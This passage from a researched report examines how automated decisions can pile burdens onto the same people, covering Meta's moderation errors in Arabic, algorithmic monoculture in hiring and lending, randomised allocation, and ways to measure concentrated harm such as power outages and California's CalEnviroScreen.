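The clearest account of errors turning into lasting penalties comes from a review that Meta commissioned. In May 2021, violence broke out in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were silencing them. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) published its review in September 2022, drawing on Meta's internal data, individual cases, and interviews with staff and users.

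On peak days, Meta had up to ten times the usual number of cases to review, and it had too few reviewers who knew Arabic or Hebrew. It also had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed some content and missed some violations in both languages, but it wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content. It also seems to have left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules, though this was harder to measure.

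Several causes probably combined. Meta may have sent posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who did not understand the dialect, and their mistakes may then have entered the data that trained the software. Meta also gives heavier penalties for praising organisations it classes as dangerous, including Hamas, which governed Gaza. Palestinians who discussed local politics were therefore more likely to break this rule and to get a severe strike by mistake.

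The false strikes made it harder for people to find an account or see its posts. Meta removed the strikes when users appealed successfully, but they stayed on the accounts of people who did not appeal. Some of those people may not have known there was anything to appeal. Meta told users when it had made their accounts harder to find in searches, but not when it had ranked their posts lower in other people's feeds.

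BSR found no evidence that Meta or its staff meant to harm any group, and called the result unintentional bias. Its review published no figures for wrongful removals or false strikes, which is a large gap. Nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules, so BSR could not calculate a false positive rate. Wrongful removals per user are still a reasonable measure of the burden on users.

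### What Meta changed

The review made 21 recommendations. In *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*, Meta accepted ten, accepted four in part, promised to study six and declined one. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 as fully implemented. Meta was already doing four of those before the review, and its definition of "complete" includes commitments to carry out only part of a recommendation.

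In November 2024, Meta made the change most relevant to false strikes: it began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but its update includes no error rates from before or after. Meta dropped two other recommendations because it had higher priorities or too few resources. One was to tell users exactly how a post had broken the rules whenever they received a strike, which Meta says it already does in the vast majority of cases. The other was to track how much content attacks particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. Civil society organisations had already called Meta's response insufficient in an October 2024 letter to the company, published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024).

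Under Meta's current one-year limit, any strike from May 2021 would have expired before the review came out. The formal penalty would have ended without anyone having to admit or correct the error, and its expiry would not have restored the audience people lost during the crisis.

Complaints about unexplained bans have continued. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. One of the banned accounts belonged to No Kings, a US protest movement against President Trump. These are individual cases, and nobody has compared them with the number of bans on other accounts.

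### Removal also protects people

Platforms remove posts to protect other users, and there is good evidence that removal affects behaviour. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments from the United States. Facebook's software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. It hid the comment if the score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned the commenter if the score passed a higher one.

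Facebook usually deletes comments just above its deletion threshold, but not similar comments just below it. Researchers compared the two groups to estimate the effect of deletion. In threads of up to 20 comments, deletion reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people. Users whose comments were deleted also broke the rules less often afterwards. They posted less for a while and then gradually returned to their usual rate, but the drop in rule-breaking lasted. Hiding a comment had no clear effect.

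The study measured rule-breaking by how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted, which is a weakness when considering false strikes. If someone lost a permitted comment and then avoided the words that had triggered the software, that would count as better behaviour. So the results show that people adapt to the filter, which is mostly good if most of its decisions are correct. But errors are probably common near the threshold, where the software's classifications are least certain.

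Removing too little can also be unfair. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used ratings by 16,221 Americans of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women, racial minorities and lesbian, gay and bisexual people were somewhat more likely to want a given comment removed. For example, the predicted chance was 33% for women and 30% for men.

The researchers then simulated teams of 20 moderators. For each comment, the program picked one team member who had rated it and followed that person's judgement. It calculated how much this moderation reduced the toxicity that each group saw in the comments. When the share of men in the pool of moderators rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

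Even a pool of moderators that matched the US population did not protect all users equally. Across four realistic pools, moderation removed between 10.6% and 13.5% of the toxicity that Black users perceived, the lowest share for any racial group. For LGB users it removed 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. LGB users received equal protection only when they made up about 40% of the moderators, or about 70% if five moderators voted on each comment. The simulation used ratings from people who were not trained moderators applying a platform's rules, so it shows how unequal protection could arise but not how large the gap is on any real site.

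These studies suggest that moderation systems flag too many harmless posts by members of some groups and miss too much of the abuse aimed at them. Hartmann and colleagues found both problems in the same services, which flagged harmless posts about gay people and missed coded attacks on them. A platform cannot fix both problems by moving its threshold. A stricter filter would catch more abuse but also put more false strikes on the accounts of the people being abused, while a looser one would reduce false strikes but miss more abuse.

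A platform could ease the conflict by treating removal and punishment as separate decisions. It could remove a post when it is fairly sure the post breaks a rule, but give a strike only when it is nearly certain. Meta already removes some posts without giving a strike. However, real offenders would take longer to reach a ban, so the people they target would have to put up with them for longer.

### Why the EU's public database cannot show who bears the burden

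The largest public record of moderation comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. When a platform restricts someone's post or account in the EU, it generally has to give that person a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also send the statement to a public database run by the European Commission. Each record covers one decision and lists the platform, the type of restriction, the law or rule behind it, the kind of content, the dates, and whether software detected the content or made the decision.

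In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million of these records, which the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days, starting in September 2023. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a substantial share of the data was inconsistent. X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies. Platforms also used the database's categories in different ways, so a difference between two platforms' records may reflect how they fill in the form.

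Even perfectly consistent records would not reveal a cumulative burden. The law forbids platforms to include personal data, so no record identifies the user. Three hundred removals in the database could belong to 300 people with one each or to 100 people with three each. On YouTube, someone with one removal might have nothing worse than a warning, while someone with three would be one strike away from losing their channel. The records also omit the user's race, religion and sexuality, so nobody can use them to compare groups.

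This rule is reasonable because a public list of everything a platform had removed from one person's account could reveal their politics, health or sex life, even if a code replaced their name. Approved researchers can separately request data that platforms keep private under the Digital Services Act, but only the platform routinely holds the full record.

According to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the law does little in practice to resolve unjustified bans. In December 2026, Meta avoided a possible fine by promising to make it easier for people in the EU to report other users' content. That may help people who see too much abuse, but it doesn't help those whose accounts Meta has wrongly closed.

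A platform could report, without identifying anyone, how many accounts in each language have one, two or three strikes, and how many strikes users have had overturned on appeal. The Oversight Board has asked for detailed reports on trends in account bans, which would be a start.

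## What happens when many organisations rely on the same model?

Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people apply to the same five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 20% of them. If the lenders' errors are independent, all five refuse about three of the 10,000 people (0.2^5, or 0.032%). If all five use one model with one cut-off, they all refuse the same 2,000 people, although each lender's error rate is still 20%.

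Systemic failure is the case in which one person receives the unfavourable decision from every decision-maker they approach. To measure how far it exceeds chance, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent failures would produce:

homogenisation ratio = (share of people whom all the decision-makers fail) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ),

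where each f is one decision-maker's failure rate. The ratio is 1 for the independent lenders and 625 for those sharing a model.

A high ratio does not prove that the lenders share anything. Suppose their models are unrelated, but a quarter of applicants have unusual records that each lender misreads 65% of the time, while the error rate for everyone else is 5%. The average error rate is still 20%, but all five lenders refuse 2.9% of applicants, a ratio of about 90. The ratio also depends on what counts as a failure. If 20% of applicants really could not repay and every lender refused only them, counting all refusals as failures would give a ratio of 625 even though no lender made a mistake.

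### Commercial systems that fail on the same cases

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for systemic failure in nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three identified emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. On all eleven datasets, the three systems for the relevant task failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The last two columns of this table follow from the error rates the researchers published.

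| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Homogenisation ratio | Share of the best system's errors that both others also made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 | 54% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 | 53% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 14%, 22%, 48% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 | 32% |

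The ratio is a poor way to compare accurate systems with inaccurate ones because it can rise much higher when systems rarely err. Its maximum is about 490 for the spoken commands and only 7.5 for the faces. The ratio makes the problem look 65 times worse for spoken commands than for faces, even though in both datasets someone whom the best system failed had about an even chance of finding another that worked.

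Systemic failures also tended to persist when the systems improved. On average, only 10% of the errors a system corrected were ones that both competitors also made, although these made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system cut its error rate on one set of texts by 2.5 percentage points, but it created as many systemic failures as it fixed (78).

People can also fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues compared two models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results coincided more than the models' did. But the models' agreement varied significantly with skin tone, while the dermatologists' did not. On the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent, compared with 1.5 points less often on the lightest.

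Some cases may be harder for every system. Difficulty alone would explain the commercial results only if about a quarter of cases were roughly three and a half times as error-prone as average. Toups and colleagues consider difficulty a partial explanation. They could not test whether shared data or components also contributed, because the companies disclose too little about how they built their systems.

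### What makes models agree

Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data by using US census records to train separate models to predict people's employment, income and health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people's records or each on different people's. Sharing records generally raised the homogenisation ratio, though not in every test. It barely changed the error rates, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the effect.

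A check by race would also have missed most of it, because the ratio was clearly above 1 for individuals but close to 1 for racial groups. The models kept failing the same people, but those people did not come mainly from one race.

Bommasani and colleagues expected the same effect from foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, but the results were mixed. Image classifiers built on a foundation model called CLIP had fewer failures in common than classifiers trained from scratch on one collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers from learning that collection's quirks. A shared component can therefore reduce shared errors if the alternative is a narrow shared dataset.

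Choosing a different company's language model may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a person affected by one is less likely to avoid it by going to an organisation that uses a different model.

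### Hiring with language models

Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rate 60 résumés and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every firm uses the same model, 75% of applicants get no interviews. When 20 firms chose models at random, that share fell to about 20%, still far above the 0.3% that would result if firms ranked applicants at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject.

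In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open models pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations and asked which one to interview. They also changed the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate. If each model's preference were a coin toss, about 1% of candidates would be excluded in this way.

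The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates systemically excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Lowest rate for any combination of race, sex and age | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Highest rate | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the overall rise has a fairly benign explanation. The post-trained models gave more weight to how well a candidate's skills, degree and past jobs matched the vacancy, so they chose the same candidate more often. Every model also compared the candidate with the same rival, and a weaker candidate should lose every time.

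The differences between groups are harder to excuse, because the candidates differed only in the details the researchers changed. Age mattered most, with the post-trained models systematically excluding 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training widened the gap between the highest and lowest rates from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Bone and colleagues' conclusion that post-training made the inequality worse therefore holds for the gap but not for the ratio.

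All ten post-trained models favoured younger candidates to some degree, so an older applicant could not have avoided the bias by applying to firms that used a different one. Human employers seem to vary more. Bommasani and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions.

### When a more accurate model leads to worse hires

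A shared model can also harm the organisations that use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can each have good reason to adopt the same more accurate algorithm, and then both make worse hires than before.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, two good and one weak. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm's own staff rank the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. A shared algorithm never ranks the weak candidate first, but ranks them second 55% of the time and last 45%. Neither method consistently favours one good candidate over the other. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate.

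| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 26% | 30% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 11% | 27.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it. Their chance of a bad hire then rises from 26% to 27.5%. The increase comes from the firm that chooses second. If it uses the same algorithm as the first firm, it must take the second name on the list, who is the weak candidate 55% of the time. If its own staff ranked the candidates afresh, they would pick the weak candidate over the remaining good one only 40% of the time.

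In Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the loss from sharing an algorithm is usually small. In one case with two firms, it was about 4% of the value of the hires, and in another with three, the value fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing does no harm, and a much more accurate algorithm benefits both firms. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms made the best hires when they used the newest language models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix of models.

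### Is exclusion by everyone a separate wrong?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but an employer doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Exceptions include refusing someone because of race or breaking a promise about how the decision would be made.

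Creel and Hellman think an arbitrary hiring rule becomes wrong when it closes off a large part of the job market. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a model's training data happened to be bad employees. The model may then mark down everyone from Williams. If one firm uses the model, this is bad luck, but if most firms do, Williams graduates lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. Creel and Hellman say that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and that an accident in the data is not one. The model could still pass every standard test of fairness between races or sexes.

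Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared models exclude more people. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof.) If there are 800 jobs and 1,000 applicants, 200 people will go without a job whether the firms use one model or many. An applicant rejected by the first firm may be next on the shared list and get a job at the second. The result differed for the five lenders because nothing limited the number of loans. They lent to nearly 10,000 people when their errors were independent, but to only 8,000 when they shared a model.

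This reply is strong for jobs and university places but weaker for loans. Hedden and Raghavan assume that lenders have a roughly fixed sum to lend, but a lender that approves everyone above its break-even point does not limit how many people it approves. The reply doesn't apply to speech recognition or content moderation, because a system that recognises one person's speech does not take a place from someone else.

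Even if the number of jobs is fixed, the choice of models can change who goes without one. If firms switch to varied models, the Williams graduates will do better, but some other people will miss out because several models each marked them down for a different quirk. Excluding them is no easier to justify, so the arbitrariness complaint is weaker than it first appears.

Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about groups. A single model is more likely to have an extreme bias than several models are to all share it. But different models can shut out a group by accident, even if none of them ranks its members last. Which risk is greater depends on how the models' biases are distributed. The hiring study by Bone and colleagues suggests a third possibility, that different models have much the same bias, so using a variety of them does little good.

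Cumulative burden depends most on whether the same people lose every time. A shared ranking that never changed would leave the same people jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent model responds to new qualifications and recent work, and that different models can reject the same people just as repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and hires A, while another ranks them C, B, A and hires C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is still left out.

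Neither variety between firms nor responding to new information guarantees variation over time. If a model treats a gap in employment as a bad sign, a rejection one year will lower the applicant's rank the next, much as being refused credit keeps a person's credit file thin.

### Lotteries and a wider choice of models

Random selection can break up the pattern even if every organisation keeps the same model. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose lotteries in which people with stronger claims have better odds. They argue that a slightly weaker claim should not reduce someone's chance to zero, and that the scores are too uncertain for small differences to decide the outcome.

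A full lottery would sometimes pass over an outstanding candidate for a hopeless one, so they also suggest a partial lottery. Suppose five employers use the same ranking of 1,000 applicants, and each has 250 interviews to offer. Without a lottery, 750 people get no interviews. Now suppose each employer interviews the top 125 and draws the other 125 at random from the next 250. Each of those 250 people has a 50% chance of an interview at each employer and a 97% chance of at least one overall. The number with no interviews falls to about 633. The people ranked 126 to 250, who would have had five interviews each, now get 2.5 on average, and the bottom 625 still get none.

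The draws have to be separate. If the software vendor held one draw and sent the result to all five employers, 750 people would still not get an interview.

Jain and colleagues estimate that partial lotteries reduce benefit and accuracy only modestly. In one simulation, a partial lottery reduced the expected benefit by 2% and systemic exclusion by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. On Swiss unemployment records, randomising half the places in a support programme made selection 0.8% less accurate at finding people who would stay out of work for a year. They also retrained the model on different samples of the data and held a lottery only among people whom some versions selected and others did not. For one type of model, this randomised almost a third of the places and reduced accuracy by 0.2%. They would not use lotteries in criminal trials, where each defendant is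 owed a judgement on the facts and is not competing with anyone.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires any of this. They think it may be fair simply to choose the best candidates when some are better qualified. Their objection is weakest near the cut-off, where the model's output hardly shows who is best.

The other remedy is to have organisations use different models. Creel and Hellman propose preventing one company's algorithm from dominating a sector, but warn that rival companies may train on the same few datasets. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms create their own post-training data, which would cost more than using publicly available data. Because the most accurate language models also make the most similar mistakes, a firm that wants a different model may have to accept a less accurate one.

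Variety has disadvantages for applicants too. In the job-market simulation by Kim and colleagues, sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only twice as likely when firms shared a model. People with the time and money to apply widely therefore gain more from variety. Applicants who found jobs also got into firms they liked better when firms shared a model, because the top-ranked applicants could choose among many offers.

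Hedden and Raghavan suggest pooling many models' assessments into one shared score. In their simulations, this led to better hires than separate models or an ordinary shared model. Regulators would also have only one system to check for bias. But someone would have to pay for all the separate assessments first, and an applicant whose pooled score was too low would get that same score at every firm.

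## Which numbers reveal a cumulative burden?

Four districts, each with 1,000 households, lose power for different lengths of time over one season. For now, we assume that every household in a district has the same outages.

| District | Hours without power | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 60% |
| B | 4 | 20% |
| C | 2 | 10% |
| D | 2 | 10% |

Utilities usually report an average, which here is five hours per household. The average would be the same if every district lost five hours. Concentric Energy Advisors' *Customer-Focused Reliability Metrics* (2026) warns that such averages can improve while some customers still have repeated or long outages.

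### Three measures of concentration

The largest share is 12 of the 20 hours, or 60%. This is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how the other districts divide the rest. Outages of 12, 8, 0 and 0 hours would give the same figure. Readers also need the number of districts to interpret it, since an equal share would be 25% in a city of four districts and 1% in a city of 100.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, compares every pair of districts:

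Gini = (sum of the differences between all pairs) ÷ (number of districts × total hours).

The six differences are 8, 10, 10, 2, 2 and 0 hours, which add up to 32, so the Gini is 32 ÷ (4 × 20) = 0.4. Equal outages would give 0. If one district had all the outages, the result would be 0.75 with four districts and close to 1 with many. Sundar and colleagues replace the number of districts in the formula with one less than that number, here 3 instead of 4, so that the maximum is always 1. Their version gives 0.53 for the same table, so two reports on the same outages could seem to disagree.

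The Gini coefficient can be the same whether one district is badly hit or two. Outages of 9, 9, 1 and 1 hours also give 0.4, although the largest share falls to 45%.

Jain's fairness index comes from research on computer networks, and a higher score means more equal:

Jain = (total hours)² ÷ (number of districts × sum of the squared hours).

For the table, Jain's index is 400 ÷ (4 × 168), or about 0.60. If some districts shared the outages equally and the others had none, the index would be the fraction of districts affected. A score of 0.60 therefore means the outages are about as concentrated as if 2.4 of the four districts shared them equally. Sundar and colleagues simulated 9,765 cases of storm-like damage on a small test grid with ten points of demand. When the program only minimised total outages, the index averaged 0.23, as if two or three of the ten points shared all the cuts equally.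 Giving two of the points double weight raised the average only to 0.24, because the cuts moved to other points.

Jain's index can give a very different score when it is applied to the benefit instead of the burden. Over a 2,000-hour season, the four districts had power for 1,988, 1,996, 1,998 and 1,998 hours, which gives a score above 0.9999. Quessongo and colleagues apply the index to the share of solar and wind energy that the grid accepted from each producer, and report scores close to 1 for their fair export limits. But no producer in that test lost more than 11.31% of its energy, so the index would have been at least 0.996 however unevenly the losses were distributed.

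None of the three measures would change if every outage became ten times as long. Like the range rule, the Gini and Jain's index can improve just because C and D lose more power.

The measures also ignore which district is which. Suppose the pattern of 12, 4, 2 and 2 hours repeats for four seasons. The Gini is 0.4 in every season, regardless of which district gets which number of hours. If the districts rotate so that each takes every place once, they all end up with 20 hours, and the Gini for the four-season totals is 0. If they keep their places, A ends up with 48 hours and D with 8, and the Gini for the totals is 0.4. To measure the cumulative burden, an analyst has to add up each district's hours before calculating the index.

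### Comparing groups over time

Suppose 800 households in A rent their homes, along with 400 in B and 200 each in C and D. Over the season, renters lose an average of 7.5 hours and owners 3.3, a difference of 4.2 hours and a ratio of 2.25.

If a household's losses become serious after ten hours, the share of each group past ten hours matters more. That share is 50% for renters and 8% for owners, a ratio of about six.

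Equal averages can hide a very unequal burden within one group. Suppose groups X and Y each have 100 households. Every household in X loses five hours. In Y, ten households lose 45.5 hours each and the other 90 lose half an hour each. Both groups average five hours, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1, yet a tenth of Y bears 91% of that group's burden. Counting households that lose more than ten hours gives 10% of Y and none of X. Lowering the threshold to four hours gives all of X and still only 10% of Y, so X looks far worse off. Reporting several thresholds makes it harder to choose the one that gives a convenient answer.

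Some utilities already publish threshold measures. United Illuminating's *UI Reliability Dashboard* defines one as the share of customers with at least three interruptions in 12 months, and another as the share with at least one interruption of seven hours or more. A household with two six-hour outages would count in neither. The standard definition of the second measure, in the New Mexico Register, also allows a version based on a customer's total time without power. That version would include the household.

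Researchers can also compare these shares between groups. MinnPost's *Minnesota advocates push for pause on utility shutoffs* (2024) reported on a study that found communities of colour in Xcel Energy's Minnesota service area were almost 50% more likely to have prolonged outages than mainly white areas.

Another measure is how long people go before their first or third adverse decision. The monthly fraud check described earlier wrongly flags 1% of innocent claimants in group X and 2% in group Y. On average, the first false flag comes after 100 months in X and 50 in Y, and the third comes after 300 months in X and 150 in Y.

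Few agencies have records that long, and shorter ones are easy to misread because many people have not been flagged by the time the records end. Suppose an analyst has 36 months of data, and 70% of X and 48% of Y have no flag yet. The analyst should count these people as having waited at least 36 months, then compare how long the check takes to flag a quarter of each group, which is 29 months in X and 15 in Y. Averaging the waiting times of only the people with a flag gives about 17 months in X and 16 in Y, which makes the groups look nearly the same.

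### Whose burden, and out of how many?

The first table treats each district as a unit, which hides differences between households. If A's 12 hours are an average of 24 hours for half its households and none for the other half, the Gini across all 4,000 households is 0.58, not 0.4. District totals also don't track people who move. If someone leaves A for C in August, no district total will show that this resident of C was already harmed by A's outages.

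Allocating help by large units can also send it to the wrong places, as it did with two vulnerability indices in Pollack and colleagues' Texas simulation. One index classed about 40% of the state's census tracts as vulnerable, but only 37% of the tracts that lost power. The other classed 38% of all tracts as vulnerable, but only 28% of those that lost power. Using either index to direct money would have reached the affected tracts no better than picking tracts at random.

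The choice of denominator matters just as much. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (Fang, Wang and Ding, 2024) divides the power cut at each point on a simulated grid by the demand there. A point with much lower demand lost nearly all its supply, while the point with the largest cut in megawatts lost a smaller share because its demand was also the largest. Requiring the Gini coefficient of these shares to stay below 0.05 raised the total cost by only 1.27%, although this was a single emergency on a small test grid.

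For benefits or loans, the denominator could be everyone in a group, those who apply or those in need. Suppose groups X and Y each have 10,000 members, of whom 1,000 need a benefit. In X, all 1,000 apply, and the agency wrongly refuses 100. In Y, only 250 of the 1,000 apply, and the agency wrongly refuses 50.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals per member of the group | 1% | 0.5% |
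| Wrongful refusals per applicant | 10% | 20% |
| People in need who go without | 10% | 80% |

X is worse off by the first measure, and Y is worse off by the other two. The third measure comes closest to the harm people suffer, but the agency has no records of people who never applied, and it may not be responsible for all of those cases.

### A window that reverses the verdict

This table divides the season's outages by month.

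| District | June | July | August | September | Season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Over the season, A has by far the most outages. Over the last two months, A has had no outages and the others have had two hours each, so an operator using that window might choose A for the next cut. A window longer than the season can also reverse the season's result. If A lost no power in the previous three seasons and the others lost five hours in each, the four-season totals are 12 hours for A, 19 for B, and 17 each for C and D.

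The older seasons matter if the aim is to share a lasting nuisance fairly among long-term residents, but they matter much less if most people in A moved there this year.

Discounting old outages avoids a sharp cut-off, but the choice of discount rate can also change which district is worst-hit. If each month's outages count for 90% as much as the next month's, A's total at the end of September is 9.0 hours and D's is 2.0. If they count for half as much, A's total falls to 1.9 and D, still at 2.0, becomes the worst-hit district.

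An average over a system's whole history has the opposite weakness of barely responding to recent changes. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish a system's average so far from its current behaviour, and note that the 1,000th decision can move the average by at most 1/1,000. If a lender approves half of a group's first 9,000 applications and none of the next 1,000, its overall approval rate for the group is still 45%.

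Leaving out exceptional days can matter as much as the choice of dates. California utilities must report their averages both with and without "major event days", when outages are unusually severe, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Electric System Reliability Annual Reports*. If A's nine hours in June came from one such day, leaving it out would reduce A's total to three hours, below B's four.

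Analysts also have to decide how much worse a long outage is than a short one. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) proposes a logarithmic index for large events because they are rare and vary enormously. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from ten hours to 100 counts the same as an increase from one to ten. This scale makes the statistics more stable but gives too little weight to long outages if each extra hour does more harm than the last.

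### How California adds up unlike burdens

A neighbourhood may have polluted water, heavy traffic and high unemployment at once, and these problems don't share a unit the way hours of outage do. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) combines measures of such problems in CalEnviroScreen, which ranks the state's roughly 9,100 census tracts by pollution and vulnerability. Version 5.0, released in July 2026, uses 23 indicators.

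CalEnviroScreen converts each indicator to a percentile, the percentage of census tracts with a lower value, and averages the percentiles within each of four categories. OEHHA's *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses a tract in Parlier, a town near Fresno, as an example.

| Category | Parlier's average percentile | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to pollution, such as ozone and pesticides | 64.57 | 1 |
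| Environmental effects, such as waste sites | 40.96 | ½ |
| Health, such as asthma and diabetes | 88.54 | 1 |
| Social and economic factors, such as poverty | 81.27 | 1 |

The first two categories have a weighted average of 56.70, and the last two average about 84.9. Dividing each by the highest value in the state and multiplying by ten gives 6.88 for pollution and 8.78 for vulnerability. Their product, 60.41, puts the tract in the top 5% statewide.

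Every step involves a judgement. Percentiles don't measure the size of differences, so a tract that already had the most pollution would keep the same score if its pollution doubled. OEHHA wants high scores to reflect many problems rather than a few extreme ones. Multiplying the two halves of the score gives a higher result when a tract scores high on both. Scores of 6.5 and 6.5 give about 42, while 9 and 4 give 36, although both pairs add up to 13. OEHHA's main reason for multiplying is that vulnerability makes pollution more harmful. In one study it cites, the link between fine particles and heart disease was 50% stronger among women in poorer neighbourhoods.

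These choices help determine which communities receive money from California's carbon market. State law reserves at least a quarter of the revenue for disadvantaged communities, mainly the top 25% of tracts. In *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023) estimated that this status roughly doubled a tract's funding under an earlier version of the tool, adding $2.08 billion over four years across 2,007 tracts.

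They then tested version 4.0 with other plausible health measures and ways of combining the data. About 16% of all tracts could gain or lose the status. A tract at the cut-off could move by 44 percentile ranks, compared with 18 for one at the 95th percentile. The tool is therefore fairly reliable for places like Parlier but poor at separating tracts near the cut-off, where the funding decision is made. These figures show how much the choices matter, not how often the tool is wrong, because there is no correct ranking to check it against.

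Adding an indicator also changes the weights of the others. Huynh and colleagues found that including more illnesses, such as cancer, would cause some tracts with large Black populations to lose their status, because it would reduce the effect of low birth weight, which is especially common among Black infants. Version 5.0 has since added diabetes, which reduced low birth weight's share of the vulnerability score from a sixth to an eighth. Whether this change hurt those tracts depends on how common diabetes is there.

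The dispute continued after the new version came out. CalMatters (2026) reported that six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top 25% in the January draft but not in the final version. State officials attributed the score changes to newer data and corrections. Huynh told CalMatters that composite scores are for exploring data, not for making decisions. OEHHA said in its *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) that changing the weights was "not feasible for version 5.0" and would need longer study.

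CalEPA's *California releases CalEnviroScreen 5.0 to identify and prioritize pollution-burdened communities* (2026) proposes letting tracts keep the status they had under version 4.0, which would soften the cut-off. Huynh and colleagues estimated that accepting tracts from two successive versions made the results about 41% less sensitive to modelling choices. But more tracts would then share the money.

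CalEnviroScreen adds up burdens from many sources, but not over time. OEHHA describes it as a snapshot and advises against using it to measure trends. To keep the air-quality figures stable, OEHHA also removes days when wildfire smoke affected the state, so the figures don't include smoke that returns to the same valley every autumn.

### Are organisations using these measures?

Official measurement of repeated burdens is most advanced for electricity. California utilities must identify the worst-performing 1% of their circuits and explain the repeated outages, and the CPUC (2026) has published the share of those circuits that stay on the list for several years. This comes close to measuring cumulative burden, but it includes outages from every cause, such as storms and fallen branches, and tracks circuits rather than people.

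Researchers apply the Gini coefficient and Jain's index to automated decisions mostly in simulations like those above. Cano and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers have traditionally checked fairness once, on a fixed set of data. It is hard to find a lender, platform or benefits agency that publishes how many adverse decisions each person has had over several years, or how those totals differ between groups.

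New Jersey uses a cumulative measure to limit individual permit decisions. According to LAist's *California spends billions based on this pollution tracker*, polluting facilities there must use a state tool, partly inspired by CalEnviroScreen, to analyse the combined pollution in a community. If a facility can't avoid harming an already overburdened community, regulators must refuse the permit.

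## How can a running system be watched for cumulative harm?

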